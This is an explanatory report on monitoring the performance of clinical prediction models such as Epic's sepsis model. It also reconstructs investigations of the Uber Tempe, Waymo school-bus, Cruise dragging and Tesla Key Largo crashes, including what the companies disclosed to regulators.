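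But the hospitals could not share one alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The test also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients met the definition within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage.

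Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals for 24 weeks without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used, so a hospital could change its measured AUC by as much as 0.09 just by switching definitions. Excluding scores that came after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures made little difference. Under the definition used in training, excluding scores that came after the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, so the model may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

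In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the 2021 results became public.

### Input drift and lost performance

Most monitoring starts with the model's inputs, because the hospital has them immediately. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of patients in each group during development, eᵢ, with the share now, aᵢ:

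PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

Suppose a hospital sorts its patients into surgical, general medical and cancer patients, and the shares move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%. Then

PSI = (−0.1) ln(0.8) + 0 + 0.1 ln(1.5) ≈ 0.063.

A common alarm level is 0.1, so nobody would investigate the shift. Yet Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients. If a model catches 90% of sepsis cases among surgical patients, 80% among medical patients and 55% among cancer patients, and sepsis is equally common in all the groups, the shift lowers its overall sensitivity from 80% to 76.5%.

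Worse, performance can fall while the index stays at zero. Suppose the shares stay the same, but a new cancer drug suppresses fever, so the model now catches only 5% of sepsis cases among cancer patients. Its overall sensitivity drops from 80% to 70%.

An index of body temperature would hardly help, because the patients who matter most to the model's performance are too few to change the distribution of its inputs much. At 7% incidence, cancer patients with sepsis make up 1.4% of admissions. If all of them moved from the fever group to the normal group, the fever group would fall from 10% of admissions to 8.6%, and the index would be about 0.002.

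The index can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. If the cancer share doubled to 40% and the surgical share fell to 30%, the index would be 0.24, but a model that worked equally well in every group would be just as sensitive as before.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend looking for the causes of drift as well as its statistical signs. Their checklist covers changes in technology, patients and behaviour. For example, a routine update to the record software may change the definition of an input, or hospitals may document more sepsis because insurers pay more for it. A hospital often knows about such changes in advance and can recheck the model when they happen.

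### Watching the alerts

The hospital can also apply the index to the model's outputs. In the 24-hospital figures, the index for patients with and without an alert is about 0.03 in the third week after the first COVID-19 case and 0.10 in the fourth. By about that time, Michigan's nurses had complained.

A control chart would probably have been faster. It plots a figure over time and draws limits around its normal variation, usually three standard deviations from the average. If a share p of n patients normally has an alert, the upper limit is

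p + 3√[p(1 − p) / n].

For a hospital with 600 patients and a normal share of 9.4%, the limit is 13%. The average share across the 24 hospitals was 11% in the second week and 15% in the third, so a typical hospital of this size would have crossed the limit a week before the index reached 0.1. Limits used in practice should be somewhat wider, because many patients stay for several days and are counted repeatedly.

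Neither method can tell whether the alerts were correct. For that, the hospital has to find out which patients had sepsis.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose a model normally catches 80% of sepsis cases, roughly what Dutta and colleagues measured at a threshold of 9, and the hospital wants to notice if this falls to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is

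n = [(1.645√(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842√(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109.

If 7% of admissions involve sepsis, that takes about 1,560 admissions. Michigan's hospital, which had about 120 admissions a day in the 2021 study, would reach that number in 13 days, while a hospital with ten a day would need five months. To check cancer patients separately, a hospital would need about 7,800 admissions if these patients make up a fifth of the total and get sepsis at the same rate.

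Mass General Brigham had about 243 sepsis cases a week. Dutta and colleagues plotted the model's AUC weekly and detected no drift, which is fairly good evidence against a large fall in AUC across the hospital system. But the system's two smallest hospitals had a combined 102 sepsis cases in the 24 weeks, too few to rule out a ten-point fall in sensitivity there.

The hospital also has to wait for the labels, which are the confirmed diagnoses. Both 2026 studies used the Sepsis-3 definition for the main comparison. It requires signs of organ damage, a culture of blood or another body fluid, and antibiotics, and this evidence can take days to accumulate. If the hospital waits until discharge, half of its sepsis patients may go uncounted for more than 11 days, judging by the stays that Kamran and colleagues recorded. Early counts also consist mostly of short stays, which may be easier or harder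 to predict than long ones.

Even a confirmed sepsis label can come too late to guide treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model could score well against that label and still warn the doctor too late.

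### Testing every month

A hospital that runs the 5% test once a month for a year has a

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model never changes. It could divide the 5% among the twelve tests, but each would then need about 208 sepsis cases instead of 109. The hospital would get fewer false alarms and slower warnings.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total that is updated with each sepsis case, instead of starting again every month. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the hospital adds ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.405, for every case the model misses and subtracts ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.134, for every case it catches. If the total would fall below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. At 80% sensitivity, each case lowers the total by 0.026 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At 70%, each case raises it by 0.028 on average, and the total climbs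 until it crosses an alarm level. Setting that level higher reduces false alarms, but the model misses more patients before anyone investigates.

### When treatment changes the label

All these tests assume that the model does not affect the outcomes it predicts, but a sepsis alert is meant to change them. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without an alert, the model flags 80 of them, and prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 40. The hospital then records 60 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its measured sensitivity is 67%, although it flagged 80% of the patients who would have developed sepsis without an alert. If it raised 400 alerts in all, its measured positive predictive value falls from 20% to 10%. The hospital might retrain or abandon the model because of these lower figures, even though they result from successful treatment.

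Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, reproduced this effect in simulations and propose a correction. In the example, it amounts to adding the prevented cases back:

sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases) = 1 − 20 / (60 + 40) = 80%.

Nobody can observe the prevented cases directly, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from the effect of the treatment and the change in how many patients receive it. Their corrected figures closely matched the true ones in simulations. In a real hospital, the method depends on knowing every important factor that influences both treatment and outcome. It also handles only one prediction per patient, while the second version of the sepsis model at Michigan typically made 93 predictions per patient.

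Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, only patients who received cultures and antibiotics count as having sepsis. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient whose organ damage has another cause, and the patient then counts as a correctly predicted case. The 2026 multicentre study acknowledges this risk, though sepsis rates at its hospitals did not change noticeably after the switch to the new version. If both effects occur at once, measured accuracy could stay steady while true accuracy rises or falls.

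Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give a much cleaner measurement, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically problematic once clinicians rely on the alerts. Mass General Brigham avoided that problem by running a model silently before launch. This provides a sound baseline, but no later measurement will be quite comparable with it.

### Rules for planned changes

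US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has relaxed its oversight of such tools. Monitoring an excluded model is mostly up to the hospital and the vendor. Independent review is a weak safeguard against lost sensitivity, because when the model misses a patient, the doctor has no recommendation to review.

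For software that does count as a device, the maker can ask the FDA to approve future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker needs no new submission for a change that follows the plan, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled software in August 2025. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, advises companies to specify and validate the changes up front and carry them out exactly as planned.

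A plan for a sepsis device might allow yearly retraining on recent records, provided the new version detects at least 75% of sepsis cases in a fixed test set and flags no more than 20% of patients. The maker would probably need a new submission to add doctors' notes as an input. The maker sets the limits before it sees the results, as in EASA's continuous safety assessment.

*AEGIS*, a proposed system for managing changes to medical AI, applies such limits to a public set of sepsis data. It rejects a retrained model if its sensitivity on 4,067 held-out patients is below 65%, and sends it to clinicians for review if the figure is between 65% and 66%. If 7% of those patients had sepsis, one percentage point of sensitivity would be about three people. The rule can be applied consistently, but with so small a margin, chance could easily put a model on the wrong side of a limit.

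### Recalls, incident reports and the FDA's plans

The FDA's older sources of evidence are adverse-event reports and recalls. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they recurred. A recall can be as small as a software correction. Both sources work best when someone notices that a particular device failed a particular patient.

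A sepsis model rarely fails so visibly. When it misses a case, the nurse sees no alert, and the record shows only that the patient developed sepsis, as many do. The Michigan researchers had to compare the model's scores with thousands of records to find the 1,709 cases it missed. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a predictive model works. A recall may mean that the maker looked for faults more carefully than its competitors did.

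The FDA has acknowledged the need for monitoring but has mostly asked questions about how to do it. Its draft guidance of January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, advises manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Later that year, the agency asked for comments on performance metrics, data sources and the results that should trigger a response, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Okunola notes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that neither the FDA nor European authorities specify methods for detecting drift, so a manufacturer could rely on a stability index without ever counting missed cases.

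On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper again asked about monitoring after sale, one of its main topics (FDA, 2026), and drew more than 500 comments. AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). International regulators are drafting advice too. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) has separate chapters on monitoring, evaluating real-world performance and retiring a device.

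In December 2026 the FDA contracted for a system to monitor AI devices in use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, says that over 1,600 devices are authorised and that regulators have had no central way to track their performance after deployment. Pooling data from many hospitals would shorten the wait for 109 sepsis cases from months to days, even if each hospital is small. But the hospitals would have to supply confirmed diagnoses as well as alert counts, and agree on a definition of sepsis.

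## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle death: reconstructing what the software perceived

On 18 March 2018, just before 10 p.m., a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for 20 months. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before impact in steps as short as a tenth of a second.

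### The records

Uber gave the investigators data from the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads. The driving system had logged what objects it detected, how it classified them, where it predicted each would go, and what it planned to do. Uber also produced a playback of the sensor data at the NTSB's request, which the investigators used to build their timeline. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a working paper in the public file, an Uber executive and a Volvo director belonged to the group that examined the system. The investigation therefore relied heavily on Uber's cooperation, which investigators of some later crashes could not count on.

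Besides the driving system's own cameras, the car had a separate monitoring device with cameras facing forwards, backwards and inwards. A tablet on the dashboard logged what it displayed and every touch. Police obtained records from the companies whose video-streaming apps were on the operator's phone.

Volvo's factory-fitted modules held only 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact. Most of it duplicated Uber's data, so investigators could use it to check Uber's figures for the car's movement. The module that records Volvo's collision-avoidance systems held no data on their operation, because those systems were off whenever Uber's system was driving.

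A conventional crash recorder, like the Volvo modules, covers a few seconds of the car's movement and the state of its seat belts and airbags, so its data could have supported only the first two findings below.

| Finding | Record that supports it | Available from a conventional recorder? |
|---|---|---|
| The car's speed and braking around the impact | Uber's log, checked against Volvo's modules | Yes |
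| The airbags did not deploy | Volvo's restraint module | Yes |
| Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and her classification kept changing | Uber's log and sensor playback | No |
| The software held back braking for one second and sounded a late alert | Uber's log, with Uber's explanation of the design | No |
| The operator was looking down | Inward-facing video | No |
| The operator was not using the tablet | Tablet log | No |
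| A television show was streaming on her account | Streaming companies' records | No |

With only the Volvo data, investigators would have known that a car hit a pedestrian at 39 mph and braked afterwards. They could easily have concluded that neither the software nor the operator had detected her.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The system tracked her until impact. The table condenses the NTSB's timeline. "Other" means an unknown object, and lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

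| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
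| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

The predictions were wrong largely because of what the software did when a classification changed. To work out how fast something is moving, it needs at least two positions:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

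Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, leaving it with a single position and no velocity. It treated an object labeled "other" as stationary. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, so whenever one of those labels lasted long enough to build up some history, the pedestrian's predicted path ran along the road instead of across it.

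A rough calculation shows how much the lost history mattered. The pedestrian was about 3 metres from the median kerb at 5.6 seconds and, judging by the lane widths, about 6 metres from it at 3.9 seconds. Her speed was therefore about

(6 − 3) / (5.6 − 3.9) ≈ 1.8 metres a second.

At that pace she would be 13 metres from the kerb 3.9 seconds later, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres. Software that kept those two positions and did not assume she would follow a lane could have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead.

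Even if the software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. Uber's design gave pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk, and this road had none at that point. The software could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

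### The second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's lane and the plan no longer worked. Uber defined an emergency as needing braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second to give it time to check whether the hazard was real, or to let the operator take control. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

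After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved the pedestrian. The software could increase braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching its maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left before impact. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when the delay began, and braking from then would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit, the same calculation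 gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

### What the operator was doing

The operator told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The inward-facing video showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

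The camera did not show what the operator was looking at. Streaming records showed a television show playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The records prove little on their own, because a show can play on a phone that nobody is watching, but together with the video and the tablet log they are strong evidence that she was watching.

Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the forward-facing video suggested. The pedestrian becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable and could have misled the investigators. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away. The driver was going 5 mph and knew someone would be there, so the test overstates what a normal driver would notice.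 The NTSB also allowed for the curve before the crash site, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to start responding.

### From the software to the company

Most of the faults the investigators identified were in rules written by engineers, such as those that discarded an object's history or delayed braking. The NTSB did not establish why the classifier kept reclassifying the object, and noted only that identifying objects is hard for any such system. The agency could still draw useful safety lessons without replaying a neural network, because it expected an experimental system to make mistakes and concentrated on what Uber had done to protect people from them.

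Uber could have foreseen this mistake. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. Yet Uber had left such crossings out of the goals its software could assign to pedestrians. It had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during testing, which left the operator to respond to an emergency like this one. Uber disabled them because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

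About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The tablet had made it easier to note unusual events, and the change allowed the company to run more cars. But the remaining operator now had more to do and no colleague to notice if she stopped watching the road. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and tend to get worse as it becomes more reliable. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

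Uber's managers could have detected the problem by watching the inward-facing videos, but they rarely watched them, and usually did so after someone reported an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. A video from the trip that ended in the crash shows her looking down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

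A separate group at the NTSB examined Uber's operations, training and safety culture. The self-driving division had over 1,000 staff but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did the safety manager's job, despite no background in safety management.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all stemming from an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The probable cause seems to give too little weight to the design, since it mentions only the operator. The recommendations are better balanced.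 The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, require and evaluate safety reports from companies that test on public roads.

### Simulating the disabled brakes

The investigators needed to know what Volvo's braking system would have done before they could say that disabling it increased the risk. The system had been off, so there was no log of its response. Volvo ran a counterfactual simulation, which changes one condition of a real event and recalculates the outcome.

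Volvo took the SUV's known position and speed and simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, varying her walking speed and angle to cover the uncertainty in the videos. The outcome of any single version, or the average outcome, might depend on a few centimetres. The simulated system detected her on a collision course at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

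Volvo chose the 20 versions to span a range, and some may be much less likely than others, so these results do not mean that the system had an 85% chance of saving her. The simulation also assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo's stated limits for the system suggest a somewhat worse outcome. It was designed to avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed when the simulated braking began, and to reduce speed by up to 28 mph. A 28 mph reduction would have left the car travelling at about 15 mph, compared with less than 10 mph in the simulation.

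Volvo also had an interest in showing that its brakes worked, so independent evidence was valuable. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at the crash speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the Volvo system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

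In a different test, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

This replay is fairly good evidence about the first decision to brake, because until then the new software receives what the real car's sensors recorded. Once the simulated car slows down, the recordings no longer match its position, and a simulator has to estimate what the sensors would have detected. The test is weaker evidence that Uber had fixed the general problem, since the engineers knew about this crash when they changed the software. It also cannot show how often the new version would brake unnecessarily.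 Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### Waymo and the school buses

In January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation into Waymo robotaxis after several passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The local school district had counted about two dozen cases, none involving a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

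NHTSA had opened its own inquiry the previous October, after a media report about a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. Waymo then recalled 3,067 vehicles. Its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), attributes the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo had programmed its cars not to block buses. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

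Waymo says its field monitoring identified an event on 22 September that it later judged to be the first of this kind. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. This is roughly how in-service monitoring should work, although the update reached the last cars eight weeks after the first event.

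On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the update, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

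The recall dealt with faulty predictions, but in this case the car stopped correctly and then moved off after a person gave it the wrong answer. As in Tempe, the company relied on a human to handle what the software could not. The NTSB has not said why the agent got it wrong. To find out, investigators would need the images on the agent's screen, how long they took to arrive, and records of the agent's training and workload.

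The preliminary report cites video evidence and notes that the bus had several external cameras, including some that photograph passing vehicles. Unlike in the Tempe investigation, the NTSB may therefore have good footage that the developer does not control. The footage can show that the car passed the bus, but not how the software classified the bus's signals. Waymo and the school district are both parties to the investigation.

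The NTSB is also investigating a crash on 23 January in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Land Line reported that the agency has used video from a school surveillance camera as well as from Waymo's cameras. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Austin's school district has reported thousands of violations in one school year, mostly by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But human drivers also encounter far more school buses, so a fair comparison would divide each group's violations by its number of encounters with stopped buses. The published counts do not include that number.

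The NTSB added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

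*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

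## The Cruise and Tesla crashes: evidence held by the manufacturer

Uber gave the Tempe investigators its logs and helped interpret them. The companies also held the best record of what their cars had done in two other crashes, in San Francisco and in Key Largo, Florida, but outsiders struggled to get it. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had a video of its car dragging a pedestrian and did not mention the dragging to its regulators. Tesla said it could not find data that its car had sent to the company within moments of a fatal crash.

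### How the Cruise car misread the collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services in the state.

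According to Exponent, the Cruise car correctly tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian until they collided, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them. The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The car needed to start braking at that moment to avoid her, but it started about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

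The dragging was avoidable. After detecting an impact, the software inferred which side of the car had been hit from the positions of nearby objects that the lidar sensors had tracked just beforehand. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in the sensors' view. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classed the collision as a side impact. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact.

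The car stopped on top of the woman and moved off again less than a tenth of a second later. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept this as a place to stop. The car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Cruise's cars could otherwise travel up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

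In Tempe, much of the software's failure came from its changing labels for the pedestrian. In the Cruise crash, changing labels did not affect what the car did after the impact, because the software treated a collision with any small or unidentified object as a collision with a person. The software got the pedestrian's position wrong, so a better classifier alone would not have prevented the dragging.

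### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it back to its premises in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. Cruise then copied the full record from the car. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and produced a detailed timeline of the next day.

| Time on 3 October | What happened |
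|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video from nine cameras, which shows the dragging, is ready, but no one at Cruise gets a notification until 6:28 |
| 3:45 a.m. | A Cruise director tells a chat channel with 77 employees in it that the car seems to have moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise meets the federal regulator, NHTSA. The video keeps cutting out, and nobody mentions the dragging |
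| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise meets California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. Again nobody mentions it |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files a written crash report with NHTSA that leaves out the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City police, fire and transport officials watch the full video without interruption and ask about the car's second movement |

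Cruise's staff had planned to play the full video at each meeting and wait for questions. They knew the most important question would be about the car's movement. Notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting record a company lawyer's view that it was the "biggest issue candidly". The city officials' reaction suggests that the plan could have worked if the video had played properly. When it didn't, the staff could have disclosed the movement in one sentence, but they did not.

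The DMV says the video it watched ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that Cruise had played the full version. Cruise examined the presenter's computer and found that he had the file and had shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but could not determine which video he had played. Two interviewees also said they had heard second-hand that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

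Cruise disclosed less to reporters, telling them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Its staff wrote that statement before they knew about the dragging, but they kept using it that afternoon, hours after senior leaders had discussed what really happened.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote Cruise's first report. Cruise reported no changes in its ten-day update and first reported the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 3 November. NHTSA's *Consent Order* acknowledges that the agency already had the full video when it received the first report. NHTSA objected that Cruise knew a material fact and left it out of the description.

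The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles, a figure that also appears in NHTSA's summary of its investigation. The financial penalties came in 2024:

- The CPUC, which did not receive the video until 19 October, imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024).
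- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million and required regular reports on Cruise's software updates, traffic violations and safety measures.
- Cruise agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms.

These add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist (2024). Losing its permits was probably the heavier punishment, because the company was trying to expand.

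Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The finding and the charge do not quite contradict each other, because the charge concerned the written report and much of the law firm's reasoning concerned the briefings. But Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Its conclusion about intent therefore deserves less weight than its timeline, which rests largely on messages written at the time.

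### The missing snapshot in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at around 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had been standing beside the Tahoe. She died, and he was seriously injured.

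The Autopilot computer had stored a "collision snapshot" of data from around the time of the crash. It showed what the car's cameras had detected, including Benavides Leon, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by The Spokesman-Review. At the time, Tesla's cars routinely uploaded such data to the company and then marked their own copy for deletion, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. Within moments of the crash, Tesla therefore held the only copy that the system was designed to keep.

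Police took the damaged computer to a Tesla technician but did not obtain the snapshot. When Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued, Tesla said it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their contents. FlowingData (2025) quotes the Post's account of their meeting, where he plugged a flash drive containing a forensic copy of the computer's memory into his laptop. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

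This was possible because marking a file for deletion usually only makes its space available for reuse, and the contents stay there until something overwrites them. An ordinary copy would leave out the deleted files, but a forensic copy reproduces the whole memory, including the space marked as free. Switching on the original computer was risky because it might have resumed routine storage cleanup and erased the evidence.

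According to *Tesla denied having fatal crash data until a hacker found it*, the Post reported that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy of the snapshot from its central database. Tesla says it made an honest mistake and had not realised it had the data. The upload confirmation supports the plaintiffs on the main point, that Tesla received the snapshot, but does not show who removed the company's copy or why.

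The hacker did not testify at the 2025 trial in Miami. The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the car had detected the danger ahead and failed to respond. Tesla blamed McGee, who had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) describes the trial as the first of its kind tied to Autopilot.

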